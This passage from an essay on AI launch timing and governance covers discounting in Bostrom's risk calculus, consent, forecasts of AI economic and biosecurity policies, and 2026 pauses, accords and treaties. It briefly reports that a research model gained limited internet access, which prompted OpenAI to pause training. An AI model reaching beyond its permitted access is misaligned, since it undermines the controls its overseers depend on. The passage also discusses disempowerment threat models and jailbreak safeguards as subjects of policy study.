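A discount rate determines how much less a benefit counts for each year people have to wait for it. Bostrom's 97% limit is calculated without discounting. With a discount rate of 3%, the average person's 40 remaining years count as about 18, and an expected 1,400 years count as about 33. The highest acceptable risk of launching now, compared with never launching, then falls to 44%.

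Discounting can also change the best delay, even when the facts about AI stay the same. Suppose the initial risk is 50% and falls by 1% a year. A planner who doesn't discount should launch immediately. With a discount rate of 3%, the best delay under Bostrom's formula is 29 years, because the distant centuries that justified the risk now count for little. But if life after the launch would be twice as good as it is now, launching immediately is again best, even at the 3% rate.

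A lower discount rate can reduce or raise the acceptable risk, depending on whether AI also extends lives. In Jones's model with infinite consumption and a risk aversion of 2, it reduces the acceptable risk from 7.1% to 3.1%, because it gives more weight to the future that extinction would destroy. If AI also doubles life expectancy, the same change raises the acceptable risk from 30% to 91%. Longer lives mean that more people are alive at any time, and a lower discount rate gives more weight to that gain far into the future. This result assumes that the population can grow. If it could not, longer lives would mean fewer births, and the total number of years lived would not rise.

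Bostrom considers only people alive now and sets aside what would be best if everyone who might ever live counted. His earlier work found that, on that broader view, very long delays could be justified if they made extinction less likely.

Even a modest concern for future people would justify a much later launch. With an initial risk of 50% that falls by 10% a year, the best launch date for people alive today is in nine years, when the risk would be 19%. If they gave up a tenth of their life expectancy for later generations, they could wait nearly 20 years, and the risk would fall to about 6%. Their life expectancy would still be more than 800 years.

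A defender of Bostrom's approach could answer that governments mostly serve people who are alive now, and voters make few sacrifices for the distant future. But people can care less about future generations and still care whether there are any. Parents who would never give up their pensions for people born in the year 3000 may still want humanity to continue.

### What people want, and who decides

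In *Full speed ahead!*, the mathematician Olle Häggström objects that Bostrom counts people's well-being and mostly ignores what they want. He thinks most ordinary people, if asked, would reject even a 1% chance of dying in an AI catastrophe in exchange for living to 1,000. Bostrom considers that people care about their relatives, but he expects this to make little difference overall, because old people may want to wait for their grandchildren's sake while young people may want to hurry for their grandparents' sake. His argument does not cover the wish for humanity to continue, which Häggström shares.

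Stated preferences are not a perfect guide either. People who have never had the chance to live for centuries in good health may not know how much they would value it. Bostrom cites a study in which more than two-thirds of hospital patients aged 80 and over would give up at most one month of a remaining year of life in exchange for excellent health. Relatives and other representatives underestimated how much the patients wanted to live. Häggström replies that overruling people because they are supposedly confused about their own interests is paternalism, and he finds it indefensible when everyone could die as a result.

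Häggström would require consent from a solid majority of the world's population before anyone launched superintelligence, and he criticises Bostrom for not mentioning consent. He thinks requiring everyone's agreement may go too far, because it would amount to a ban. Supporters of an early launch can point out that waiting also harms people who never agreed to it. But a majority that chose to wait could later change its mind, which would be impossible after extinction.

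A vote would also show that people's interests conflict. Bostrom expects old, sick or poor people to gain most from an early launch, since they have less to lose and less time to wait. Giving extra weight to the worst off would therefore make the best launch date earlier. It could make the date later if we thought a life was complete at about 70, because the young would then have the most to lose. Bostrom rejects that view because old age might no longer bring illness and loneliness.

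In all these models, a single planner makes the decision for everybody, but at present AI companies would make it. In *At what point do we decide AI's risks outweigh its promise?* (2024), an article from his Stanford institute, SIEPR, Jones warned that entrepreneurs may tolerate more risk than the average person. In his first model, with a 1% yearly risk, a developer with log utility would run the AI for 40 years, while a public with a risk aversion of 2 would want it shut off after four and a half. A law that required public permission would change that decision even if it didn't make the AI safer.

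## How much difference particular policies would make

A government needs to estimate a policy's effects to weigh its benefits against its drawbacks, but most arguments about AI don't include such estimates. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela et al., 2026) reports estimates for six policies from 69 economists, 52 AI experts, 38 superforecasters (people with a record of unusually accurate predictions) and 401 members of the public.

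Respondents estimated each policy's effect on annual GDP growth and on labour force participation, the share of adults who have a job or are looking for one. They did this once for the AI progress they expected and once for rapid progress, in which AI surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks by 2030. Economists gave rapid progress a 14% chance on average. AI has improved quickly since the survey closed in February 2026, so the estimates for rapid progress may deserve more weight than a 14% chance would justify.

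### Six economic policies

All six are proposals for the United States:

- Retraining support would offer up to $25,000 a year, for up to two years, to people who lose jobs in industries at high risk of automation. A 0.5% payroll tax would pay for it.
- More generous unemployment insurance would replace 75% of the same workers' previous pay for up to 18 months. Employers would pay higher payroll taxes.
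- A universal basic income would give every adult citizen $1,000 a month, paid for by a 15% value-added tax (VAT).
- A "Manhattan Project for AI" would spend about $120 billion a year on AI research and infrastructure, with money from a 0.7% VAT.
- A compute tax would charge the heaviest users of electricity for AI $50 per megawatt-hour and send the money to consumers.
- A job guarantee would offer any adult a federally funded job at $15 an hour or more, paid for by a 0.5% VAT.

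The table gives economists' median estimates for 2030 in percentage points. The first number in each pair is for expected AI progress and the second is for rapid progress.

| Policy | Effect on yearly growth | Effect on participation | Economists in favour | Public in favour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retraining | +0.1 / +0.2 | +0.5 / +1 | 71.8% | 78.5% |
| Unemployment insurance | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 | 62.3% | 64.0% |
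| Basic income | 0 / 0 | −2 / −2 | 37.4% | 47.9% |
| Manhattan Project | +0.3 / +0.2 | 0 / 0 | 55.8% | 44.6% |
| Compute tax | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 | 30.5% | 55.2% |
| Job guarantee | 0 / 0 | +1 / +2 | 13.7% | 57.1% |

Small percentages can still matter in a large economy. The Forecasting Research Institute's summary, *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, equates one percentage point of labor force participation with 2.76 million people. If annual growth were 3.2% instead of 3% for five years, the economy would end up about 1% larger, or roughly $300 billion a year at its present size.

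Retraining is the only policy that economists expect to raise both growth and participation. It is also the most popular policy in all four groups, though economists see only a 10% chance that the government will adopt it by the end of 2026.

### Why the forecast effects are small

Some of the policies are small compared with what they are meant to change. The Manhattan Project's $120 billion a year is about a quarter of the $448 billion that five large technology companies invested in 2025, and one economist thought public money would replace private money. The compute tax would add $50 to an average electricity price of about $133, but only for consumption above a high threshold.

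Other policies have effects that offset each other. A basic income would raise spending, but some people would work less and the VAT would discourage consumption. Better unemployment insurance could help people find jobs that suit them but also make them search longer.

The median can also be zero when economists disagree, for example if a third expect a gain, a third expect a loss and the rest expect no change. Karger and colleagues report that economists were split in this way over whether unemployment insurance would raise participation, so the median of zero is weak evidence that the policy would have no effect.

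The economists also expect AI to change growth only moderately. Their median forecast for 2030 is growth of 2.5% a year, or 3.3% if AI progress is rapid. If AI adds less than a point to growth, we can't expect a policy that helps people adjust to AI to add much more. Someone who expects 15% growth and mass unemployment, as in the extreme scenario from Korinek and colleagues, has little reason to rely on these estimates.

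Several economists doubted that policies for workers could keep up with rapid AI progress, since AI might take over jobs faster than people could retrain. Without any of the six policies, the economists expect rapid progress to reduce labor force participation from about 62% now to 55.5% by 2050. Even the job guarantee would restore at most three of those 6.5 points, by their median estimate.

Respondents judged each policy separately, so the estimates can't simply be added together. For example, retraining might achieve more alongside a programme that created jobs, while two programmes that helped the same people might achieve less than the sum of their separate estimates.

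### What growth and participation leave out

Most economists support better unemployment insurance even though their median estimate is that it would change neither growth nor participation. Some value it as a way to stabilise society. The payments may barely change GDP and still determine whether a family can keep its home after someone loses a job.

Labour force participation is an even poorer guide to welfare. It falls by the same amount whether a parent chooses to stay at home with a baby or a discouraged worker gives up looking for a job. A basic income that lowered participation by two percentage points would take about 5.5 million people out of the labour force, and whether that was bad would depend on why they left and how much the economy still needed their work. Mass unemployment would not lower participation if the people who lost their jobs kept looking for work.

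The job guarantee would raise participation more than any other policy, yet 56.8% of economists oppose it. Many doubted that the government would find useful work for people, and a pointless job raises participation as much as a valuable one.

More growth may not make people happier either. Economists predicted that rapid AI progress would bring faster growth than slow progress, but slightly lower average life satisfaction in 2030 (6.5 versus 6.7 on a scale from 0 to 10).

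The most serious omission is catastrophic risk. The Manhattan Project has the largest estimated effect on growth, and one economist attributed this to its making rapid AI progress more likely. The AI Futures Project or MIRI would see that as the main argument against it. Only 34.6% of AI experts and 21.1% of superforecasters support the project, but the figures don't show that safety is the reason. Karger and colleagues suggest that AI experts may instead fear that government-directed research would displace better private research.

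GDP could stop being a meaningful measure. Some of the respondents who expected the most growth pointed out that nobody knows whether production in space would count towards American GDP, or whether the United States would still exist.

### Safeguards against AI-enabled epidemics

Some forecasters have estimated the effect of policy on a catastrophe directly. Williams, Righetti and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards*, asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters about human-caused epidemics, accidental or deliberate, that kill more than 100,000 people. The median expert put the chance of such an epidemic in 2028 at 0.3%, or 1.5% if AI could match a top team of virologists at troubleshooting laboratory experiments. Most respondents did not expect AI to reach that level until after 2030, but OpenAI's o3 model had already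 reached it by April 2025, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*.

The experts then imagined that AI had enabled half of non-experts to make live influenza virus. They put the yearly risk at 1.25% without new safeguards and 0.4% with two new safeguards. One was keeping the most powerful models closed and protecting them against jailbreaks, which are tricks that make a model break its developer's rules. The other was a law in major economies requiring companies that make synthetic DNA to screen their customers and orders. If these rates lasted ten years, the safeguards would cut the chance of at least one such epidemic from about 12% to 4%.

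*Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* models only attacks by a lone person, but it gives an idea of how many lives are at stake. If AI enabled an extra 10% of science graduates to make a virus as complex as influenza, and also helped them plan attacks, the yearly risk of an epidemic might rise from 0.15% to 1.0%. That increase of 0.85 percentage points would mean about 12,000 more deaths a year on average. The two safeguards lower the risk by the same amount in the experts' forecasts, so they would save about as many lives if the epidemics were equally deadly.

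The 0.4% estimate assumes both screening of DNA orders and restrictions on open models, but only screening is widely accepted. The Trump administration supports it, as do Narayanan and Kapoor, who oppose restrictions on open models. Because the estimate combines the two safeguards, it doesn't show how much protection would be lost by requiring only screening.

Later evidence suggests that the danger was smaller in 2025 than the virology test implied. *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, by Parry, Williams and colleagues, describes a randomised trial in which 153 novices spent eight weeks attempting laboratory work involved in reconstructing a virus. All three main tasks were completed by 6.6% of those with only the internet and 5.2% of those who also had AI models, a difference that could be due to chance. Forecasters had expected 12% of the internet-only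 group and 27% of the AI group to complete them.

After learning the results, the forecasters lowered their median estimate of the risk of a major outbreak in 2028 from 0.3% to 0.2%. If the yearly risk is 0.2%, no safeguard can reduce it by 0.85 percentage points. But the trial used models from mid-2025, and AI has become much more capable since. The forecasters said they would raise their estimate to 0.7% if a later trial found that 25% of novices succeeded with AI and 5% without it. The safeguards' value therefore depends on how much AI helps people in a real laboratory, which a written test doesn't measure.

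### Delaying one company's next model

At the end of November 2026, Anthropic said it had delayed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model until at least January. The company wanted time to deal with safety and security concerns, according to *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026). The delay is at least six weeks, but the AI Futures Project's model suggests that it postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. In *Reacting to Dario's “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) thinks the true figure is slightly higher.

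The effect is so small because Anthropic's research continues in the meantime. When training begins, the company can presumably use better methods and make up most of the lost time.

A waiting period would achieve more. Companies would have to wait before using each new model to help make later ones more capable. Anthropic is trying a wait of 14 days. Lifland estimates that keeping this up while AI takes over AI research would delay the full automation of that research by about two weeks, and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four weeks. A wait of 60 to 90 days, which Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has proposed for legislation, would delay the first milestone by about two months and the second by three and a half to five months.

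A 14-day wait can achieve more than a six-week delay because the wait applies to every new model and slows the process by which AI speeds up its own development. But the estimates are very uncertain, and those for the longer wait are based on the generous assumptions that it starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement.

Delay also helps only if people use the extra time to make AI safer. Suppose the risk of catastrophe is 50% and safety work reduces it by a tenth of its level each year, as in one of Bostrom's examples. Three extra days would lower the risk to about 49.96%, and five extra months to about 48%. Anthropic may gain more from the security work it does during the six weeks than from delaying dangerous capabilities by two or three days.

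### Why a forecast given a policy is not the policy's effect

Karger and colleagues told respondents to ignore the circumstances in which a government might adopt each policy. The instruction matters because a government's reasons for adopting a policy may also affect the outcome.

Suppose the world is equally likely to be dangerous or safe, and nobody knows which. Without a treaty on AI, the risk of catastrophe is 60% in the dangerous world and 10% in the safe one. A treaty would halve the risk in either, to 30% or 5%. Countries see more warning signs in the dangerous world, so they adopt a treaty 40% of the time there and only 5% of the time in the safe world. Out of 4,000 possible futures, we would expect:

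| | Futures | Catastrophes |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous world with a treaty | 800 | 240 |
| Dangerous world without a treaty | 1,200 | 720 |
| Safe world with a treaty | 100 | 5 |
| Safe world without a treaty | 1,900 | 190 |

Catastrophe happens in 245 of the 900 futures with a treaty (27%) and in 910 of the 3,100 without one (29%). These figures are correct as forecasts, but the small gap between them greatly understates the treaty's effect. If countries adopted the treaty in all 4,000 futures, there would be 700 catastrophes (17.5%), compared with 1,400 (35%) if they never adopted it. The treaty therefore lowers the risk by 17.5 percentage points, about eight times the gap between the forecasts.

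The forecasts are so close because they describe different mixtures of worlds. Nearly nine in ten futures with a treaty are dangerous, compared with fewer than four in ten without one. A forecast given the treaty uses the mixture in which countries actually adopt it:

0.89 × 30% + 0.11 × 5% ≈ 27%

To find the risk if countries adopted the treaty whatever the circumstances, we have to use the original, equal mixture:

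0.5 × 30% + 0.5 × 5% = 17.5%

A helpful treaty can even look harmful. If countries adopted it 60% of the time in the dangerous world, the forecast risk would be 28% with a treaty and 25% without, though the treaty would halve the risk in every world. The error can also make a policy look better than it is. Governments that trust each other may be more likely to sign a treaty and also less likely to race or go to war without one, in which case the effect of trust would be attributed to the treaty.

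In *Prediction market does not imply causation*, the blogger Dynomight uses the war in Ukraine to illustrate the problem. Traders might think a nuclear launch is more likely if NATO sends tanks. The tanks might provoke the launch, but NATO leaders aggressive enough to send tanks might also do other things that provoke it. In that case, refusing to send the tanks would not necessarily make the world safer.

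This is a particular problem for futarchy, a proposal to let prediction markets choose policies. *Futarchy is parasitic on what it tries to govern* accepts that markets are very good at predicting events they don't influence, but argues that this success doesn't extend to markets whose prices determine government policy.

An early attempt to forecast the results of AI policies faced the same problem. In 2023, the forecasting platform Metaculus and the Future of Life Institute held a workshop where participants estimated the chance that more than ten developers would be at the forefront of transformative AI in 2030. Their estimate was 51% under one hardware policy and 68% under another. The gap could partly reflect the conditions that would lead a government to control hardware. The sample was also small, with only five or six people answering a typical question.

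Researchers can ask forecasters directly for a policy's effect, as Karger and colleagues did, but nobody can check the answer later, because the same country can't be observed both with and without the policy. Researchers can also ask for separate forecasts in a dangerous world and a safe one. In the treaty example, this would reveal the full effect, but the method works only if forecasters know which differences between worlds matter.

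A lottery would be more reliable. If a government chose at random which regions received retraining support, the regions with and without it would otherwise differ only by chance, so comparing forecasts for the two groups would estimate the policy's effect. The laboratory trial also assigned novices to groups at random. Random assignment isn't possible for a treaty that covers the whole world.

The AI Futures Project's estimate for Anthropic's delay avoids the problem in another way, because the group changes only the training date in a model. The result is an estimate of the delay's effect, though its accuracy depends on the model's. The biosecurity forecasts are harder to interpret. If experts imagined that governments would require DNA screening mainly after an attempted attack, their 0.4% would apply to an unusually dangerous world, and the safeguards would do more good than the forecast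 suggests.

To estimate the overall risk in the treaty example, a forecaster should average 27% and 29%, weighted by how likely a treaty is, which gives about 29%. A legislator deciding whether to support the treaty should instead compare 17.5% with 35%, unless the legislator already knows which world is the real one.

Kokotajlo's estimate of a 15% risk under Plan A could be either kind of figure. If the United States and China would make such a deal only after a frightening accident, the 15% may apply to a world where AI has proved hard to control, and the same deal might leave less risk in an average world. If they would make it only once they trusted each other, a deal that campaigners pushed through without that trust could leave the risk well above 15%.

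## Whether governments will act in time

Plan A can lower the risk only if the United States and China adopt it, and its designers give something like it a 5–20% chance of happening. People who doubt that good policy will come in time usually give one of three reasons: that nobody controls the path technology takes, that competition keeps companies and countries from holding back, or that governments will lose their reason to serve people once AI does people's work.

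### Whether technology follows a fixed path

Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil founded Mechanize, a company that wants to automate the whole economy. In *The future of AI is already written* (2025), they compare humanity to a stream running into a valley. Barriers can delay the stream but can't stop it from reaching the bottom. The founders think governments can't choose between AI that assists workers and AI that replaces them, because AI that replaces workers will be far more useful and somebody will build it. (Matthew Barnett of Mechanize is not the Barnett who works at MIRI.)

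Barnett and colleagues' main evidence is that inventors often reach the same result independently. In 1886 Charles Hall in the United States and Paul Héroult in France each discovered the process still used to smelt the world's aluminium. Lawyers for Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray filed papers for almost identical telephones on the same day in 1876. Spain and the Aztec empire developed separately for over 10,000 years, yet both had irrigation, currency and standing armies. They conclude that a problem often has only one efficient solution, which people find soon after it becomes possible.

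They accept that governments have held back some technologies, but think this works only where a good substitute exists. The United States could do without most nuclear power because coal and gas also produce electricity. Nothing could replace nuclear weapons, so many countries built them. Governments have held back human cloning for a generation, but this is weak evidence against their view because cloning would take decades to give any country an advantage.

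In *Technocalvinism*, Luke Drago replies that people have steered technology before. The Aztecs put wheels on children's toys but never used them for transport. Governments and investors supported renewable energy for years before it could compete with fossil fuels, and now it can. Drago also calls the Mechanize theory unfalsifiable, because its defenders can say that any technology people chose not to build offered no decisive advantage.

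Barnett and colleagues concede that governments may be able to delay or regulate a technology, though they could point out that wheels eventually became common in Mexico. For AI policy, a delay may be enough. They estimate that the computing power to train GPT-4 became available around 2020, and OpenAI trained the model in 2022. Two years is short in the history of technology, but at the rate METR measured in 2026, AI time horizons would grow about a hundredfold in that time. Even if somebody is bound to build a certain kind of AI, policy could affect how well prepared people are when it arrives.

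The blogger keller, in *Water Above the Ocean*, agrees that technology largely shapes society but thinks how change happens still matters. Britain was bound to lose its empire, but Canada and Australia became independent slowly and peacefully, while Indian independence displaced millions and killed hundreds of thousands. keller also points out that Barnett and colleagues, who are unconditional optimists, spend only a paragraph and a half on their claim that full automation will be good. Their evidence concerns only whether it will come.

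### Who gains from a story of inevitability

The Mechanize essay ends with a job advertisement for engineers who want to "help accelerate the inevitable". Drago thinks the advertisement explains why the company makes its argument. Few people can do this work, so the company benefits if they believe that refusing would change nothing.

James O'Sullivan, in *The Politics Of Superintelligence*, similarly accuses the whole industry of "the manufacture of inevitability". If people believe superintelligence is near, investors fund it, researchers join the companies building it, and governments put off regulation to avoid handicapping their own firms. All of this makes the prediction more likely to come true. Kulveit, in *Jan Kulveit's Shortform*, suspects self-deception also plays a part. He guesses that people who stake their careers on making human labour worthless will try hard "to not see the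 choice".

A claim can be true even if it benefits the people who make it. Readers could question Drago's motives too, since he has his own company and wants engineers to build AI that assists workers. O'Sullivan also argues that, since the mid-20th century, researchers have been promising human-level AI within a couple of decades. That record is a weaker reason for doubt now that AI can complete some tasks that take people more than a day. His point about self-fulfilling predictions is stronger, because companies and countries decide how fast to develop AI partly by guessing what their rivals will do.

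### Whether competitors can afford restraint

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that companies which insist on close human oversight will lose business to companies that let AI decide. Countries face similar pressure in defence and economic policy. Rules that limit AI also lose some of its value, and the more value they lose, the harder companies will try to evade them. If only some countries adopt such rules, the most powerful economies may end up in the countries whose people have the least influence. Kulveit and colleagues therefore expect limits on AI to be mostly stopgaps.

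Whether competition rules out restraint depends on what the competitors want. Suppose two companies each value the possible outcomes as follows:

| | Rival restrains itself | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Restrain | 3 | 1 |
| Race | 4 | 2 |

Racing is better for each company whatever its rival does, so both race and get a payoff of 2, although each would get 3 if both held back. A government would have to penalise racing to change this.

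Now suppose that racing alone is dangerous enough to be worth only 2.5. Each company would then prefer to hold back if its rival did too. If *p* is the chance that the rival holds back, restraint is the better choice when

3*p* + 1(1 − *p*) > 2.5*p* + 2(1 − *p*)

which means when *p* is above two-thirds. A government might not need to punish anyone in this case. It could let each company see what the other was doing, which is the purpose of the inspections in Plan A.

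Kokotajlo's argument that countries have a selfish reason to hold back assumes something like the second case. Strong evidence of misalignment could move companies and countries towards that case by making racing alone less attractive. A widespread belief that nobody can stop AI would move them away from it, because it lowers *p* and can make companies race even when all of them would rather not.

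### How governments could lose their reason to serve people

Kulveit and colleagues think governments serve people partly because of elections and partly because they need people to pay taxes, staff the police and army, and run the courts and government offices. Even a dictator needs soldiers who will follow orders. Drago and Laine (2025) argue similarly in *The Intelligence Curse* that powerful organisations look after people who bring them money or could threaten their power.

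Together, the two works describe a process with roughly these steps:

1. AI becomes cheaper and better than people at most work, and companies that don't replace their workers lose to those that do.
2. Governments collect less tax from wages and more from the profits of AI companies. Spending on schools and training no longer increases their revenue.
3. AI takes over much of policing, surveillance, warfare and administration. Governments then depend less on soldiers and officials who might refuse an order, and can stop protests before they grow.
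4. AI companies use their wealth to influence laws and public opinion, which brings them more wealth.
5. Elections may continue, but ignoring voters costs a government less than it used to, so their votes change less.

People could lose their influence without any AI system seizing power or disobeying anyone, so solving alignment would not prevent it. Kulveit and colleagues think the loss could be permanent, and that people might eventually be unable to afford land, energy and food because AI systems could use the same resources more profitably. They say nobody has a concrete, plausible plan to stop it. Redistribution would replace lost wages but leave people dependent on a government that no longer needed them.

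### The comparison with oil states

Countries that get much of their income from oil or minerals, rather than from their citizens' work, tend to grow more slowly and have more poverty than countries with diverse economies. Economists call this the resource curse. Drago and Laine expect AI to have a similar effect on governments.

The record of oil states is mixed. Oman and Equatorial Guinea both received slightly more than $8,000 per person a year from natural resources between 1995 and 2014, and each had been ruled by a single autocrat since the 1970s. Between 1971 and 2010, child mortality in Oman fell from 159 deaths per 1,000 births to 9. In Equatorial Guinea, infant mortality fell only from 263 to 109. According to research that *The Intelligence Curse* cites, the threat of revolt led Oman's rulers to build a welfare state.

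Norway did better still. Its oil fund holds over $1.7 trillion, more than $300,000 per person. Norway already had a stable democracy and an honest civil service when it discovered oil. Another study that Drago and Laine cite found that most countries became less democratic after discovering oil, but those that were already fairly democratic did not. The outcome therefore depends heavily on the institutions a country has before the money arrives, which is encouraging for established democracies.

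Drago and Laine give two reasons why AI could be worse than oil. First, oil runs out, so its owners have some reason to develop the rest of the economy, while AI keeps improving. Second, oil states still need people to guard and govern them. If AI did this work, a threat of revolt like the one that helped Omanis would be much less credible.

They suggest watching where governments get their revenue. Corporate taxes provided 11.5% of government revenue in the average OECD country in 2022. Oil provides about 30% of Norway's revenue and 75% of Saudi Arabia's, while mining provides about a third of the Democratic Republic of the Congo's. The share from natural resources is a poor warning sign by itself, because Norway and the Congo have similar shares but very different living standards.

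The comparison with oil states has other limits. An oil field keeps much of its value without improvement, but an AI company has to stay ahead of rivals that could undercut it. If competition made AI cheap, customers would receive much of the benefit, and no company would earn profits like those of an oil state. Democracies also spend heavily on people who no longer work, and politicians are reluctant to cut pensions because older people vote. But these countries still need workers, so their treatment of retired people doesn't show how a government would treat its citizens if it needed none of them.

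A gradual loss of power might also give people time to notice it and respond. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such scenarios, points out that they assume uninterrupted progress in AI while people lose influence. Kulveit and colleagues expect companies to use their growing wealth to prevent an interruption. That is plausible once AI produces most of a country's income, but in 2026 governments still depended on workers, taxpayers and soldiers, so the intelligence curse doesn't explain why governments would fail to act now. If the theory is right, they should give citizens lasting protection, such as part ownership of AI, before that dependence ends.

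### What companies did in 2026

On 18 August, OpenAI announced a two-week pause of some of its reinforcement learning, which trains models by trial and error, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules* (2026). It stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October because a research model had gained limited internet access. OpenAI reports in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) that its most advanced training now runs without live internet access, and that a central system can stop a job's model output within 35 seconds of a halt order.

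These pauses weaken the claim that no company can risk stopping. But the second pause lasted only 11 days, about a tenth of the time METR's time horizons take to double. OpenAI chose when to start and end it, and no law required it to do either.

Dario Amodei of Anthropic has called for AI companies to slow down together. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he announced the delay to Anthropic's next training run, which the AI Futures Project thinks will postpone dangerous capabilities by only a few days. Anthropic also stopped the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improve. Amodei said Anthropic chose the delay without an incident prompting it. These commitments are voluntary too. He wants Congress to require longer waiting periods, which would bind every company, but this is only a proposal.

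Companies that try to slow down together may also face legal trouble. The Associated Press's *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown* (2026) reports that chatbot subscribers sued the four companies on 18 September, alleging that their leaders had made an illegal agreement among competitors by publicly supporting a slowdown. Amodei had asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver for safety talks, while Sam Altman of OpenAI had said that safety work need not wait for one. In *AI & Antitrust* (2026), the US Chamber of Commerce reported that most of the antitrust experts it asked opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators.

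Antitrust law is binding and the companies' promises to slow down are not, so a cautious lawyer might advise a company against the coordination that would let it slow down without falling behind competitors, even though the lawsuit doesn't show that a joint slowdown is illegal. A law requiring every company to slow down would largely avoid this problem, because the companies would not need to agree among themselves.

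On 29 September, President Trump and the leaders of several AI companies signed the White House accord. Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026), in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, report that the signers included Amodei, Sundar Pichai of Google, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Elon Musk. The companies agreed to set up internal controls, hire an independent auditor to check them, and have a board committee review the results. Trump called the accord "morally binding", and its text says only that it may make sense to turn these steps into law over time. Wheeler (2026), in *Trump’s ‘morally binding’ AI pact is not enough*, objects that companies can still decide how much oversight they receive.

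### What governments agreed in 2026

On 9 November, six countries and ten companies signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, including France, Canada, OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. The signers promised to share alerts about serious incidents and to allow outside testing "where appropriate", according to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026). The text sets no deadlines or common limits on risk and doesn't force any company to delay a model. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign. Google and Meta had accepted voluntary commitments at the White House six weeks earlier, so they don't reject all such promises.

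Two weeks later, UN Secretary-General António Guterres called on countries to develop within a year a global framework for managing AI risks, with independent oversight, as Al Jazeera reported in *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year* (2026). The deadline makes it easy to see whether countries respond, but Guterres can't compel them to.

On 30 November, the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, called for countries to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. In *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), the Prime Minister's Office says that Britain will use its 2027 presidency of the G20 to seek a "Manchester Compact" covering human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial uses of AI. The compact is still a proposal.

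Britain could pass its own binding law sooner, and a parliamentary committee called for one in September. Burnham indicated that international principles should come first, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026). A common standard would keep British companies from bearing the costs alone. But if every country waits for the others, none will act, and Britain would also lose the chance to show that a law can work.

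Talks on autonomous weapons show how slow such diplomacy can be. On 21 November, after 13 years of discussion, governments meeting in Geneva agreed to start developing international rules. Experts have two years to draft a text, according to The Science Diplomat's *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty* (2026). Governments have not decided whether it will be legally binding. The United States had proposed a five-year path to a nonbinding agreement, and Russia has also resisted binding rules.

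Meanwhile, the Pentagon wants a new Autonomous Warfare Command to begin operating by October 2027, about a year before the text is due (DefenseScoop, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, 2026). Diplomats have moved from discussing rules to negotiating them, but armed forces may be using many autonomous weapons before any rule applies.

None of the new measures legally requires a company to slow down or a country to limit its AI. The European Union has a binding law, the AI Act of 2024, but it took several years to draft. In 2025 the European Commission proposed simplifying it because of growing international competition, so even a binding law can weaken under the pressures Kulveit and colleagues describe.

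### What experts expect

Well before the events of 2026, experts doubted that governments would act. In mid-2024, Ojanen, Anttila and colleagues surveyed 29 European policymakers, researchers and other specialists for *Governing rapid technological change* (2025). They used a two-round Policy Delphi, a series of questionnaires designed to bring out disagreements about policy. Respondents rated how desirable and how likely various developments were.

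Of those who answered, 86% considered strong global governance of AI by 2030 desirable, but only 28% thought it likely, and another 36% were neutral. Most (81%) also expected AI to develop too fast for governments to keep up over the next ten years, and only 9% thought governments would soon severely restrict larger models for safety reasons. In the second round, 80% opposed relying on industry to regulate itself, as most of the American measures of 2026 do.

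The sample was small, with the 28% representing about six people, and very few respondents worked in industry. Respondents also rated likelihood on a five-point scale, so the figure is not a 28% probability. Still, the gap between what they wanted and what they expected is wide enough that a few different answers would not close it.

Economists see a similar gap in domestic policy. Retraining was the most popular policy with every group in the survey by Karger and colleagues, yet economists gave it only a 10% chance of adoption by the end of 2026. That deadline left Congress less than a year, so the chance of adoption by 2030 could be much higher. But if a popular policy that required no agreement with China was still unlikely to pass quickly, lack of public support can't be the only obstacle.

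### What would show that governments can keep pace

At the rate METR measured, AI time horizons would grow about tenfold in the year Guterres proposed and a hundredfold in the two years allowed for the weapons text. No legislature can rewrite its laws that quickly, but Congress may not need to if it passes one law that lets a regulator change testing requirements whenever models improve.

The Delphi respondents thought that keeping European regulation up to date depends more on the capacity to enforce and update rules than on how they are worded. 84% rated sufficient money and staff for regulators as important, and 78% chose powers to amend the rules. Fewer chose a technology-neutral definition of AI or zones where companies can test products under supervision. A large budget for an AI regulator would therefore be better evidence that a government can keep pace than a declaration of principles.

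The clearest evidence would be a regulator in the United States or China overruling a leading company and stopping it from training or releasing a model. Voluntary pauses can't show that a regulator is able to do this, because they happen only when a company agrees. It would also be informative if a company or country kept to a limit for several months while a rival moved ahead, since the argument from competition implies that it would abandon the limit.

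The intelligence curse theory needs a different test, because a government could regulate dangerous models well and still neglect its citizens. The theory would look weaker if AI companies came to pay a large share of taxes and voters could still raise those taxes or restrict the companies. Cuts to education and public services while AI revenue grew would support it. Kulveit and colleagues also suggest tracking how many major corporate decisions AI makes and how much elections and other democratic processes still influence policy.

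Britain's G20 presidency and Guterres's deadline both fall in 2027, the year the AI Futures Project expects AI that can replace the best human researchers. If that forecast is right, governments would have to agree on a framework and enforce it within months. If AI spreads as slowly as Narayanan and Kapoor expect, an agreement in 2027 could still come early enough to matter.

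## Choosing policies without knowing which future is coming

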